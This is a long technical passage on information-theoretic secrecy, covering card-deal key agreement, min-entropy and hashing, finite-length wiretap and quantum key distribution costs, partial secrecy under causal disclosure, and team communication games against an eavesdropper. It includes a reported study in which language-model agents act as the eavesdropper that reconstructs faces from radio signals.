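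1. Agent 1 picks a card it lacks at random, say 9, and announces that its cards are among 1, 2 and 9.
2. Agent 3 holds the 9, so it knows that agent 1 has 1 and 2, and that agent 2 has the rest.
3. Agent 3 announces that the deal is one of the following:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 2, 9 | 3, 6, 7 | 1, 4, 5, 8 |
| 1, 9 | 4, 6, 8 | 2, 3, 5, 7 |

Each agent finds its own hand in only one row, so it learns the deal. No card stays with the same agent in all three rows, so the eavesdropper cannot tell who holds any given card.

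Suppose the first speaker holds a cards and the others hold b and c, with b ≤ c. This method works when a(b − 1) ≥ c and there are at least a + 1 ways to choose c cards from b + c − 1. These conditions ensure that whichever of agents 2 and 3 holds the extra card can list a + 1 different deals in which every card changes hands at least once. In the example, the two sides of the first condition are equal, since 2 × 2 = 4.

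For larger teams, Fernández-Duque and Goranko break the problem into smaller ones. One agent names k cards and says that it holds k − 1 of them. The team sets those cards aside and solves the problem for the rest of the deck, repeating the step if necessary. There are then k possible deals of the named cards and k possible deals of the rest. An agent with cards in both parts pairs each deal of one part with a deal of the other, matching the true deals with each other, and announces the k combined deals.

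This always works if one agent holds one card fewer than a multiple of k, the others hold multiples of k, and nobody holds more than (k − 1)² cards. For example, hands of 5, 12, 18 and 24 cards qualify with k = 6. Fernández-Duque and Goranko also prove that a team of m agents can solve the problem for any sufficiently large deck of n cards if each agent holds at least ½√(n/m) cards, though the theorem doesn't give a minimum deck size.

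The guarantee is weak in the same way as the one for the sum announcement. In their example with hands of 2, 3, 3 and 3 cards, the number of possible deals falls from 92,400 to three. The eavesdropper's uncertainty falls from 16.5 bits to at most 1.6, and the eavesdropper has at least a 1/3 chance of guessing the entire deal. It may also learn that an agent does not hold a particular card. In the table above, for example, agent 2 never holds the 1. The methods generally fail if the eavesdropper has cards of its own, because announcements about cards that the speaker lacks may then reveal too much.

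### How much key a short string yields

Most shared knowledge is less tidy than a deck of cards. The sender and the ally may share a string of data that the eavesdropper knows something about, but be unable to say which parts. To turn a single such string into a key, they need to know how well the eavesdropper could guess it, which Shannon entropy doesn't measure. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a random 1,000-bit string that the eavesdropper knows completely half the time and not at all otherwise. The equivocation is 500 bits, but the eavesdropper can guess the string more than half the time.

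Min-entropy measures the best guess directly:

H∞(W) = −log₂(the probability of the most likely value of W).

If the eavesdropper has side information, the formula uses the eavesdropper's average chance of guessing W correctly. In the 1,000-bit example, the min-entropy is just under 1 bit.

The leftover hash lemma says how long a key the sender and the ally can extract. They publicly pick a random hash function from a family in which any two different strings have a 2^−ℓ chance of producing the same ℓ-bit output. If the string has m bits of min-entropy given everything the eavesdropper knows, then the distance ε between the actual key and a perfect one satisfies

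ε ≤ ½√(2^(ℓ−m)), so a key of length ℓ = m − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2 is safe.

Here ε is the most that the probability of any event, including a successful attack, could change if this key replaced a perfect one.

The proof bounds the probability that two independent draws of the string give the same key. This happens if the strings are identical, which has probability at most 2^−m, or if the hash function maps different strings to the same output, which has probability at most 2^−ℓ. Two independent perfect keys would match with probability exactly 2^−ℓ, so the excess is at most 2^−m. A standard inequality converts this excess into the bound on ε.

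Suppose the string has 300 bits of min-entropy and the ally needs 100 public bits to correct its copy. As Dodis and colleagues show, publishing 100 bits reduces min-entropy by at most 100, so at least 200 remain. For ε = 2^−40, or about one in a trillion, the key can have

200 − 80 + 2 = 122 bits.

Extracting a key at this level of security loses 78 bits of min-entropy, however long the string is. The loss is negligible for a string with a million bits of min-entropy, but a string with fewer than 79 cannot give even one key bit at that level. The card players avoid the loss because their uncertainty is already uniform.

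### What short blocks cost

Quantum key distribution shows how these costs add up in practice. The sender and the ally exchange light signals that an eavesdropper cannot measure without causing errors. They compare a random sample of their results to estimate the error rate, and from this they work out how much the eavesdropper could know about the rest. Tan, Regula and Tomamichel (2026), in *Making the most of leftovers*, calculate how much key they can extract from a limited number of rounds. With a 1% error rate, 2,000 rounds and a total security error of at most 10⁻¹⁰, the budget is approximately:

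| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Raw bits, one per round | 2,000 |
| Revealed to estimate the error rate | −561 |
| Allowance for what the eavesdropper may know | −670 |
| Public corrections | −378 |
| Check that the two strings match | −37 |
| Cost of hashing | −70 |
| Secret key | 284 |

This is 0.142 bits per round. With 100,000 rounds the rate rises to 0.671, and the asymptotic limit is 0.838. Much of the loss comes from sampling. The true error rate is 1%, but 561 test rounds are too few to establish this with the required confidence, so the calculation allows for an error rate of almost 10% in the untested rounds.

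Tighter security proofs can recover some of the loss without changing the equipment. These proofs exclude unlucky events, such as a test sample with far fewer errors than the other rounds. If such an event has probability p, older versions of the leftover hash lemma add 2√p to the security error, whereas the version that Tan and colleagues prove adds only p. To keep this term below 10⁻¹⁰ under the older bound, p must be below 2.5 × 10⁻²¹, which requires a more pessimistic estimate of the error rate. For 10,000 rounds, the new bound raises the key rate from 0.385 to 0.456.

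Wiretap codes pay a similar price. Yang, Schaefer and Poor (2017), in *Wiretap Channels*, show that a sender with n symbols can reach a secret rate of approximately

C_s − √(V₁/n) Q⁻¹(ε) − √(V₂/n) Q⁻¹(δ).

ε is the chance that the ally decodes the message wrongly, and δ is the limit on leakage, measured as a distance from perfect secrecy. V₁ and V₂ measure how much the effect of noise varies on the two channels. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability ε, which is 3.09 when ε is 0.001. The sender therefore gives up some of its rate to allow for unusually harmful noise on the ally's channel, and some to allow for unusually mild noise on the eavesdropper's.

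Take a radio channel on which the signal is twice as strong as the noise at the ally's receiver and half as strong as the noise at the eavesdropper's. The secrecy capacity is 0.5 bits per symbol. With ε and δ both at 0.001, the formula and a matching upper limit give:

| Symbols | Achievable secret rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

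These figures leave out smaller terms, which matter most for the shortest codes. The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many symbols.

### When the eavesdropper is unknown

All these calculations need some limit on what the eavesdropper knows. *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) explains that in quantum key distribution the sender and the ally do not know the state they share with the eavesdropper, and that most of the work in a security proof goes into bounding its entropy. *Security proofs for practical QKD* (2025) rejects as not rigorous the shortcut of finding a minimum that holds for every possible eavesdropper and hashing down to that length. An eavesdropper that measured every signal could leave them with no secret bits, but it would almost certainly cause enough errors to fail the test. The proof therefore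 has to bound the chance that an eavesdropper both passes the test and knows too much.

Listening to a radio or reading a shared chat causes no errors, so the sender can't detect an eavesdropper by checking for them. The sender has to decide which eavesdroppers are plausible and choose a code that is safe against each of them. Suppose the ally misreads 5% of binary digits and the eavesdropper misreads somewhere between 10% and 20%. The sender should plan for 10%. A code that is safe against an eavesdropper with better reception is also safe against one with worse reception, because the first could always add errors to imitate the second. A thousand digits can then hide about 183 bits, compared with 436 if the eavesdropper were known to misread 20%.

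Sometimes no single possible eavesdropper is worse than all the others. Suppose the sender has two chat channels and knows that an eavesdropper is reading one of them, but not which. The sender can put a random bit on one channel and the sum (mod 2) of that bit and the secret on the other. An eavesdropper who reads either channel alone learns nothing about the secret, but two eavesdroppers who combine what they read can recover it. A list of possible listeners therefore has to include any groups that might pool what they hear.

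If the eavesdropper knows more than the sender assumed, hashing fails gradually. λ extra bits of information reduce min-entropy by at most λ, by the same result that covers public corrections. The 122-bit key in the earlier example was based on an assumed 200 bits of min-entropy.

| Extra bits the eavesdropper knows | Bound on ε |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻⁴⁰ |
| 20 | 2⁻³⁰ |
| 40 | 2⁻²⁰ |
| 78 | 1/2 |

Every two extra bits double the bound. Shortening the key to 82 bits keeps ε at 2⁻⁴⁰ even if the eavesdropper knows 40 bits more than expected. The card protocols have no such margin. After the sum announcement, an eavesdropper who learns that the sender holds card 0 can work out every hand.

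### Eavesdroppers that infer more from the same signal

A sender can also underestimate how much an eavesdropper will work out from what it receives. *When Eavesdroppers Reason* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in semantic communication, where a neural network turns an image directly into a radio signal that carries only the information relevant to the task. Conventional encryption is hard to apply because the signal often isn't a string of bits.

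In their simulations, the sender transmits photographs of faces. The eavesdropper is a former user who still has the encoder but not the decoder, and who doesn't know how the radio channel is distorting the signal at that moment. A system of AI agents, run by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tries to reconstruct each face:

1. One agent searches for an image and a channel that together would have produced the intercepted signal. It can backtrack or start again if it gets stuck.
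2. Another uses image-quality software and a vision model to judge whether the result looks like a coherent face.
3. Another uses an image generator to clean up promising results. The system then checks the cleaned image against the intercepted signal and discards it if the two don't match.

Tang and colleagues count an attack as successful if face-recognition software rates the reconstruction as similar enough to the original. When the signal and the noise are equally strong, the agents succeed 30% to 50% of the time. An older attack, which runs a single fixed search, almost never succeeds on the same signals, even with knowledge of the channel. When the signal is about three times as strong as the noise, the agents succeed more than 75% of the time.

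Part of the improvement comes from the image generator, which supplies knowledge of what faces look like. The generator is less reliable without the agents' checks and often produces someone else's face. At higher signal strengths, the full system succeeds up to 10 percentage points more often than a version that has the generator and information about the channel but lacks the checks.

This doesn't contradict the wiretap theorems, which hold for any eavesdropper, however well it reasons. The agents can only recover information that was already in the signal or in their own knowledge of faces. But judged by the older attack, the system would have seemed almost completely safe at the lowest signal strength. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time shows that at most log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 1.3 bits of min-entropy protect the face, at that standard of similarity. A failed attack doesn't establish a minimum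 level of protection, because a better attack may exist.

The eavesdropper in the experiment has the advantage of access to the encoder, and faces are unusually predictable. But ordinary language is predictable too, and agents that rely on hints or allusions have no physical model for calculating min-entropy. They can test their messages on the strongest models available, but these tests show only what those models can infer.

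## Revealing part and hiding the rest

A sender with too little key to hide everything has to choose what to reveal. Suppose a new cache appears each day at one of the same four sites, all equally likely, and the sender and the ally share one fresh key bit a day. The ally must always learn the exact site, which takes 2 bits, so by Shannon's bound at least 1 bit a day leaks. The eavesdropper also picks a site each day and finds out afterward where the cache was.

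The sender could save up its key, encrypt the whole location every other day, and name the site openly on the days between. The eavesdropper is then wrong three times in four on the encrypted days and never wrong on the other days, for an overall error rate of 37.5%.

A better plan is to announce a pair of sites every day and encrypt which of the two holds the cache. If the cache is at site 3, the sender says "upstream", which leaves sites 1 and 3, and encrypts the bank with the day's key bit. The eavesdropper is now wrong 50% of the time.

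Both plans use the same amount of key, leak the same number of bits and let the ally learn everything. To the eavesdropper, the first is a reveal-or-conceal strategy, so the eavesdropper's error rate lies on a straight line between 0% with no key and 75% with 2 key bits a day. The second plan does better because it spreads the key evenly over the days. The first key bit used on a day raises the eavesdropper's error rate from 0% to 50%, while the second raises it only to 75%.

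The difference is larger against the raider, which gains 1 at the right site, loses 1 at the wrong one and can stay home. It earns an average of 1/2 a day under the first plan and nothing under the second, where its odds of picking the right site are never better than even.

### A game against the eavesdropper

Cuff (2010), in *Using a Secret Key to Foil an Eavesdropper*, treats the problem as a zero-sum game with many rounds:

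1. Chance draws a state X for each of n rounds, independently and with known odds. The sender sees all n states at the start.
2. The sender broadcasts a message of R bits per round, which it computes from the states and a key of R₀ bits per round.
3. In each round, the ally takes an action Y and the eavesdropper takes an action Z. The sender and the ally receive π(X, Y, Z), and the eavesdropper loses the same amount.
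4. Before the next round, the eavesdropper sees what the state and the ally's action were. This is causal disclosure.

The highest average payoff that the sender and the ally can guarantee is

Π = max min E[π(X, Y, z(U))],

where E is the expected value and the minimum is over the eavesdropper's rules z for choosing an action once it knows U. The maximum is over all ways of choosing U, V and Y that satisfy

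R ≥ I(X;U,V) and R₀ ≥ I(X,Y;V|U),

with Y depending on X only through U and V. U is what the sender makes public, and V is what the key protects. In the better of the two plans, U is the pair and V is the exact site. The ally goes to the site, so Y = X. The message needs I(X;U,V) = 2 bits and the key needs I(X,Y;V|U) = 1 bit.

Schieler and Cuff prove that the sender and the ally can guarantee this payoff in every round, not just on average. The ally also gains nothing by watching the eavesdropper and adapting to it. The same strategy therefore works against an eavesdropper that the ally cannot see, or against several.

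If the ally must learn every state exactly, the two conditions become R ≥ H(X) and R₀ ≥ H(X|U), and there is a short proof that no strategy can do better. Write M for the message and Xⁿ for all n states. Then

nR₀ ≥ H(Xⁿ|M) = Σ H(Xᵢ|M, X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁).

The first step uses Shannon's bound, and the second splits the total uncertainty into one term per round. When the eavesdropper chooses its i-th action, it knows exactly M and the earlier states. Its uncertainty before each action therefore averages at most R₀ bits, and the sender can decide only what form that uncertainty takes.

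To reach the limit, the sender splits its message in two. The first part describes U openly, using I(X;U) bits per round. The second part contains the H(X|U) bits the ally still needs, encrypted with a one-time pad. Together they take H(X) bits, so the message is no longer than it would be without secrecy. To the eavesdropper, the true states look like U with fresh random noise in each round, so knowing the earlier states doesn't help it guess the next one.

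### How much error a key can buy

There is a simple formula for an eavesdropper that wants to guess the state. Let φ be the curve made by joining the points (log₂ n, (n − 1)/n), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with straight lines. Schieler and Cuff show that the highest error rate the sender can force is

Π(R₀) = min{φ(R₀), 1 − P_max},

where P_max is the probability of the most likely state. Each point on the curve represents an announcement that narrows the state down to n equally likely candidates. Hiding which one is true takes log₂ n key bits, and the eavesdropper guesses wrong (n − 1)/n of the time. For the four sites:

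| Key bits per site | What the sender announces | Eavesdropper's error rate | Error rate with reveal-or-conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The site | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | The site or a pair, on alternate days | 25% | 18.8% |
| 1 | A pair | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1.58 | Three sites | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| 2 | Nothing | 75% | 75% |

The cap, 1 − P_max, is the error rate of an eavesdropper that hears nothing and always guesses the most likely state. The sender can often force this error rate with less key than perfect secrecy needs. Suppose the cache is at site A with probability 1/2 and at B or C with probability 1/4 each. If it is at B, the sender announces "A or B"; if at C, "A or C"; and if at A, one of these two announcements chosen at random. The two sites named are then equally likely. One key bit hides which is right, and the eavesdropper is wrong half the time, as it would be if it always guessed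 A. Perfect secrecy would take 1.5 key bits. The extra half bit would stop the eavesdropper from ruling out a site, but ruling one out doesn't help it guess correctly more often.

Revealing part of the information can greatly reduce the key bits needed when one state is much more common than the others. *A Framework for Partial Secrecy* (Cuff, 2010) considers a string of binary digits that contains more 0s than 1s. Suppose about 100 of 1,000 digits are 1s. Compressing the string and hiding all of it takes 469 key bits. The sender can instead reveal the positions of 800 of the 900 zeros, chosen at random, and encrypt the remaining 200 digits, about half of them 1s, with 200 key bits. The eavesdropper then gets about 100 digits wrong, as many as if it had heard nothing and guessed 0 every time. If the sender used the same 200 key bits to encrypt the first part of the string and revealed the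 rest, the eavesdropper would get only about 43 wrong.

For other payoffs, Cuff reduces the choice of U to a linear program. Each announcement leaves the eavesdropper with certain odds, and the sender needs to consider only a finite list of them, those at which the eavesdropper is indifferent between enough of its possible actions. Each entry on the list requires some amount of key and yields some payoff. The sender chooses the mixture of entries with the highest average payoff that uses no more key than is available and averages out to the true odds of the states. Against the raider, the sender needs two kinds of announcement. Naming the site uses no key and gives the raider 1, while naming a pair uses one key bit and gives the raider 0. With R₀ key bits a day, the raider therefore averages 1 − R₀, and any key beyond one bit a day is wasted.

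### One-bit secrecy

The measure of secrecy breaks down unless the eavesdropper is assumed to see the earlier states, though that assumption may seem too generous. Without it, using a single key bit to decide whether to flip every digit of a random string or none causes an eavesdropper who guesses digit by digit to make as many errors as any key could. Two key bits do the same for the four sites if the sender reuses them to encrypt every location in a list of 1,000.

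This trick fails if 0s and 1s aren't equally likely. If 90% of the digits are 0s, a transmission that is mostly 1s has obviously been flipped. Schieler and Cuff rotate the string instead. A string of 1,000 digits usually has 1,000 different rotations, and across them each position holds every digit of the string once. The sender openly reveals the set of rotations and encrypts which one is the true string, which takes about 10 key bits. In any position, 90% of the rotations have a 0, so the eavesdropper can do no better than guess 0 throughout.

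Even 10 bits is more than necessary. *Secrecy Is Cheap if the Adversary Must Reconstruct* (Schieler and Cuff, 2012) proves that the eavesdropper's error approaches its maximum as long as the number of possible keys keeps growing with the length of the string, however slowly. If the sender accepts an error below the maximum, however slightly, a fixed number of keys is enough for strings of any length. The information theorist Hirosuke Yamamoto posed the problem in 1997 and published a lower bound on the key rate, but the bound turned out to be zero.

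All of these schemes leave the eavesdropper with a short list of candidates, and it needs only a little outside information to pick the right one. The table compares the plans for 1,000 sites when the eavesdropper hears only the message and when it also sees each site after the event.

| Plan | Key bits | Error rate, message only | Error rate, past sites visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse one 2-bit key for every site | 2 | 75% | 0.075% |
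| Encrypt every other site | 1,000 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Announce a pair each day | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Encrypt everything | 2,000 | 75% | 75% |

The two-bit scheme scores the same as full encryption until the eavesdropper sees the first cache. The eavesdropper then works out the key and learns the other 999 locations.

*The Henchman Problem* (2014) repairs the measure differently, by letting the eavesdropper submit a long list of guesses at the whole string and basing its score on the best one. Two guesses are enough to defeat the flipping scheme.

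### What causal disclosure costs

Causal disclosure is realistic if the ally acts on what it hears, because an eavesdropper can watch where the ally goes. It is also a useful precaution when the sender doesn't know what else may come out. The amount of extra key needed depends on how much the eavesdropper sees. If W is its view of each past state and action, the condition on the key becomes

R₀ ≥ I(W;V|U).

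If the eavesdropper sees nothing of the past, the right side is zero, so any positive rate of key is enough. If it sees each past site with probability 1/2, the sender needs half as much key and can force a 50% error rate with half a key bit per site. The sender needs the key only to keep the eavesdropper from using what it sees of the past to predict the future.

Suppose instead that the eavesdropper gets a blurred look at each day's site just before it acts, but remembers nothing from earlier days. Schieler and Cuff show that any positive rate of key then makes the message useless to it, leaving it with only the blurred look. If the eavesdropper does see the past, also seeing the future through the same blur doesn't help it.

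The sender also needs less key when the eavesdropper learns of each cache late. If the delay is ten days, the sender can use the same key bit for ten days and will have switched to a new one by the time the eavesdropper learns the first of those sites. The pair plan then needs one key bit every ten days instead of one a day. Schieler and Cuff prove that when the ally must learn every state, a delay of d rounds can reduce the key needed by at most a factor of d.

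### Equivocation as a special case

Causal disclosure also connects this approach to the older practice of measuring secrecy by equivocation. Suppose the eavesdropper, instead of picking a site, states a probability for each one, and loses log₂(1/q) if it gave the true site probability q. Its best policy is to state the odds it believes, and its expected loss is then its remaining uncertainty in bits. If it sees the earlier sites, its total loss over n rounds is

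Σ H(Xᵢ|M, X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁) = H(Xⁿ|M),

which is the equivocation. Without causal disclosure, the total would be Σ H(Xᵢ|M). For the two-bit scheme that comes to 2,000 bits, although the eavesdropper's uncertainty about the whole list is only 2 bits.

Cuff (2013), in *Optimal Equivocation in Secrecy Systems a Special Case of Distortion-based Characterization*, derives from this that the highest equivocation per round is

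H(X) − [R(D) − R₀]₊,

where R(D) is the fewest bits per round that keep the ally's average error down to D, and the brackets mean that a negative difference counts as zero. For the four sites, with no errors allowed and one key bit per site, this gives 2 − (2 − 1) = 1 bit.

Both plans at the start of this section reach that maximum, even though the eavesdropper is wrong 37.5% of the time under one and 50% under the other. Cuff calls equivocation "blunt" for this reason. Many different codes maximise equivocation, including those that alternate between full encryption and none, so a sender that maximises it may still be wasting its key. Equivocation is still used, however. *Secure Semantic Communication over Wiretap Channels* (2025) applies it to a sender that encrypts both an observation and the meaning behind it. *Successive Refinement of Shannon Cipher System Under Maximal Leakage* (2023)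 considers a sender that sends a rough description first and a refinement later, and again obtains equivocation from causal disclosure by choosing a logarithmic loss.

### When the ally is sometimes wrong

If the sender can't fit everything into the message, the ally's movements can reveal the secret to an eavesdropper. Suppose that each day's cache is on the north or the south bank with equal probability, and the sender can broadcast only 500 bits to cover 1,000 days. The sender and the ally score a point on each day when the ally goes to the right bank and the eavesdropper goes to the wrong one. With no message, they score on 25% of days.

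The sender can get the ally to the right bank 89% of the time by coding all 1,000 days together. The sender uses the 500 bits to pick one of 2⁵⁰⁰ itineraries from a codebook, and the ally follows it. An eavesdropper that knew nothing would go to the wrong bank half the time, so the allies would score on 44.5% of days.

Now suppose the sender encrypts all 500 bits with a one-time pad. The eavesdropper learns nothing from the message, but it has a copy of the codebook and watches the ally. After about 500 days, it has seen enough to rule out every itinerary but one. From then on it goes wherever the ally goes, and the allies never score again. Their average is about 22%, worse than if the sender had stayed silent.

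Another 500 key bits solve the problem. The sender and the ally use them to choose one of 2⁵⁰⁰ codebooks, which together cover all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible itineraries. The ally's past movements then give no clue to its next one, and the allies score on 44.5% of days throughout. The key is now twice as long as the message, and the additional bits hide a pattern in the ally's behaviour instead of the contents of the message. Cuff pointed out in 2010 that key beyond the length of the message could be useful, and Schieler and Cuff describe the result as surprising.

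With only 500 key bits, a better plan is to send the exact bank on every other day, encrypted, and let the ally guess on the rest. The allies then score on 37.5% of days. The effect of the extra key depends on what the eavesdropper sees of earlier days:

| What the eavesdropper sees | Score with 500 key bits | Score with 1,000 key bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Where the caches were | 44.5% | 44.5% |
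| Where the ally went | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| Both | 37.5% | 44.5% |

These figures come from Schieler and Cuff's formulas for this game, which their numerical work suggests are the best possible. Seeing the caches does less harm than seeing the ally because the caches match the itinerary only 89% of the time. Each cache gives the eavesdropper about half a bit of information about the itinerary, so the eavesdropper needs all 1,000 days to identify it.

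The ally can create the same kind of doubt about its own movements. To reach 40.2%, it deliberately goes to the wrong bank for its itinerary on 11% of days, chosen at random. It finds fewer caches as a result, but the eavesdropper can no longer recognise the itinerary in time. In a wiretap code the sender adds the randomness, but here the ally must add some too.

### A noisier channel in place of a key

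A sender without a key can use the eavesdropper's worse reception to protect the hidden part. In *Source-Channel Secrecy with Causal Disclosure*, Schieler, Song and colleagues (2012) divide the message into a public part, which describes U, and a secret part, which they protect with a wiretap code. The channel's secrecy capacity can then take the place of a key. Secrecy in Wyner's original sense, where leakage per symbol approaches zero, is enough, and strong secrecy would not raise the payoff.

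The public part should be public only in that the sender doesn't protect it. Suppose the secret is a string of digits, 40% of them 1s. The sender transmits one channel digit for each digit of the string. The ally receives every channel digit correctly, and the eavesdropper misreads 30% of them. The eavesdropper also sees each true digit before guessing the next.

- If the eavesdropper heard nothing, it would guess 0 every time and be wrong 40% of the time.
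- If the sender transmits the string as it is, the eavesdropper believes what it receives and is wrong 30% of the time.
- If the sender uses the two-part code and the eavesdropper somehow knows the whole public part, it is wrong only about 16% of the time.

The last figure makes the code look worse than none. But the eavesdropper's reception is too poor to decode the public part, which contains 0.66 bits per digit, of which its channel delivers only 0.09. It has to make up the difference from the true digits it sees as it goes along. Schieler and colleagues show that this takes a fraction

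(0.66 − 0.09)/0.66 ≈ 86%

of the string. Until then the eavesdropper is wrong 40% of the time, and only afterward does its error rate fall to 16%. The average is about 37%, close to the maximum. A sender that repeated the public part over a clear channel would lose most of this benefit. Schieler and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the payoff, but it doesn't match what their codes achieve in general, so the exact tradeoff is not known as it is for keys.

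### Several senders

*Secrecy in Cascade Networks* (2014) extends causal disclosure to a chain of three agents, in which the eavesdropper hears both messages and sees everyone's past actions. *Multi-terminal Strong Coordination subject to Secrecy Constraints* (Ramachandran, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2024) considers two senders that observe different things and transmit to one ally over a shared noisy channel. Each sender shares a separate key with the ally.

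Their standard of secrecy is stricter than Cuff's. What the eavesdropper receives must be almost independent of everything the senders observe and everything the ally does, so there is no public part. The ally's actions must also have a chosen statistical relation to the observations, and the whole record must look as if each round had been drawn independently at random. An eavesdropper that watches the earlier rounds therefore learns almost nothing about the later ones.

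Ramachandran and colleagues find codes that meet this standard and a limit on what any code could do. The codes reach that limit if the senders' observations are independent given the ally's side information, and if the ally receives a fixed, noiseless function of each sender's signal. In that case, the result gives the exact minimum amount of key the first sender needs when the second has an unlimited amount.

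In one of their examples, each sender observes a random bit. The ally should copy the first sender's bit if the second sender's bit is 1, and do nothing if it is 0. For instance, the first sender might know which river bank a cache is on, and the second might know whether it is safe to go. Suppose the ally hears both senders perfectly, while the eavesdropper hears the first perfectly and only noise from the second.

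The first sender doesn't know on which days its information matters, so it has to send it every day. This takes one key bit a day, which Ramachandran and colleagues prove is the minimum. If the first sender can see in advance what the second sender will transmit, it can leave out its bits for the days when the ally will stay home. It collects the remaining bits into a single encrypted block, so the eavesdropper can't tell which days they belong to. The first sender then needs only half a key bit a day, and the two senders together transmit 1.5 bits a day instead of 2.

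## Choosing when to speak

A sender with a fixed amount of key can plan in advance what to reveal each day. Many teams instead decide at each step whether to speak, because talking helps them coordinate but may also help an opponent that acts on what it hears. *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies for a Multi-Agent System* (Kartik, Sudhakara and colleagues, 2022) models this as a zero-sum game between a team of two agents and an eavesdropper.

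Each agent has a private state that only it can see, such as how much fuel it has left. There is also a public state that everyone sees. A round goes as follows:

1. Each agent decides whether to start an exchange. If either does, the team pays a fee and the two agents tell each other their private states, though the exchange sometimes fails.
2. The eavesdropper picks up whatever the channel gives away.
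3. All three act. The agents' actions change their own private states, and the eavesdropper's action changes the public state, which can make later exchanges less reliable or more expensive.

The team wants the lowest expected total cost, including fees, against an eavesdropper that makes the best possible reply to its strategy. This is the min-max cost. Kartik and colleagues describe three versions of what the eavesdropper can observe:

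- **Open messages.** It learns everything the agents tell each other.
- **Encrypted messages.** It learns nothing about the contents, but it sees whether each agent tried to communicate.
- **Imperfect encryption.** It also receives a noisy version of the contents.

In every version, the agents know everything the eavesdropper knows, including what it has overheard. The results don't cover an eavesdropper that knows something the agents don't.

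### Planning from what everyone knows

The two agents know different things, so neither can easily predict what the other will do. Kartik and colleagues address this by imagining a coordinator that has only the information all three players share. Because the coordinator doesn't know an agent's private state, it can issue a rule rather than a direct order to speak, such as "speak with probability 80% if your fuel is low and 10% otherwise". The agent then applies the rule to what it knows.

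The coordinator tracks the common information belief, π, the probability of each combination of states and private information given what is public. The eavesdropper has the same public information and knows the team's rules, so π is also its belief. The coordinator updates π using Bayes' rule after every message, silence or visible action. The eavesdropper has nothing private to reveal, so its strategy doesn't affect the update.

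The team can then plan backward from the last round. Let V(π) be the lowest cost it can guarantee from belief π onward. There are two calculations for each round t, one for acting and one for speaking:

V_act(π) = min over action rules, max over the eavesdropper's actions, of E[cost of this round + V_{t+1}(next belief)]

V_t(π) = min over speaking rules of E[fee if anyone speaks + V_act(next belief)]

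Kartik and colleagues prove that V₁, at the initial belief, equals the team's min-max cost, and that the rules found this way achieve it. They also show that the agents can forget most of their history. With open messages, an agent needs only its current private state and the public record. With encryption, it also needs the states from the last successful exchange, provided the eavesdropper can tell which exchanges succeeded. The calculation can still be very large because it covers every belief the eavesdropper might hold.

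### How much to signal

Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021) proved the more general theorem behind this result in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* and worked through a numerical example in which one of two sites is vulnerable. The sender knows which, and the ally can defend one site. The eavesdropper can attack both sites at once or aim at one.

| Attack | Damage if the ally defends the vulnerable site | Damage if it defends the other site |
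|---|---|---|
| Both sites | 10 | 20 |
| Vulnerable site only | 15 | 15 |
| Other site only | 0 | 0 |

A single round in which the sender speaks first shows the tradeoff. Let p be the probability that the listeners assign to the likelier site, which the ally defends. The expected damage is 10p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p from an attack on both sites and 15p from an attack aimed at the likelier site. The eavesdropper therefore aims at the likelier site when p exceeds 0.8.

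If the sender stays silent, p is 1/2 and the expected damage is 15. If it names the site, p is 1 and the expected damage is still 15. Any strategy that only chooses between naming the site and staying silent therefore has an expected damage of 15. But if the sender names the right site 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, p is 0.8 and the expected damage falls to 12, because the ally is usually in the right place and the eavesdropper is not quite confident enough to take aim.

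The full game lasts 15 rounds, and damage in each round counts 10% less than in the round before. The listeners hear each signal only after they have acted. An eavesdropper that attacks the wrong site is out of action for a while. If it attacks the right one, it stays active, and a new vulnerable site is chosen at random. If it attacks both sites, it has a 30% chance of being put out of action.

Kartik and colleagues estimate the min-max cost at 65.2. With the same damages and probabilities, a sender that never signalled would lose about 71, and one that always revealed the site would lose about 84. Always revealing the site is now worse than silence because an eavesdropper that knows where to aim never disables itself.

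In the computed strategy, the eavesdropper aims its attack once p passes 0.72. The sender signals strongly when the odds are even, but reveals almost nothing near 0.72, because even a slight hint could trigger an aimed attack. The sender also reveals more when the shared belief favours the wrong site than when it favours the right one. These results come from a neural-network approximation, and the search may have missed a better strategy.

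### What the timing of a message reveals

Encryption doesn't prevent leakage if the decision to speak depends on the secret. Suppose a convoy passes on one day in ten, and the sender transmits an encrypted warning only on those days. The eavesdropper can't read the warnings, but it always knows when the convoy is passing. The eavesdropper therefore learns h(0.1) = 0.47 bits a day, as much as if the sender had announced the convoy openly.

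The sender can hide the real warnings among dummy messages, which the ally decrypts and ignores. The table shows what happens if the sender transmits dummies on a random share of the days without a convoy. A raid still gains or loses 1, but here the result depends on whether a convoy passes that day.

| Share of other days with a dummy | Messages per 100 days | Chance that a message is real | Leakage per day | Raider's gain per 100 days |
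|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 0.47 bits | 10 |
| 1/9 | 20 | 50% | 0.27 bits | 0 |
| 4/9 | 50 | 20% | 0.11 bits | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the timing completely takes ten times as many messages, but twice as many are enough to stop the raider from profiting. The speaking rules in the 2022 model allow this kind of randomisation, and how many dummy messages are worth sending depends on the fee for each exchange.

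### When allies don't know each other

In the games above, the sender knows who its ally is. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which chance assigns players to two teams and only the minority knows who is on which. (In the party game Chameleon, the odd one out instead knows less than the others.) A hidden-role equilibrium is a joint strategy that does best for the majority when its opponents know the strategy and choose their best reply. The value of the game is the result the majority can expect from this strategy.

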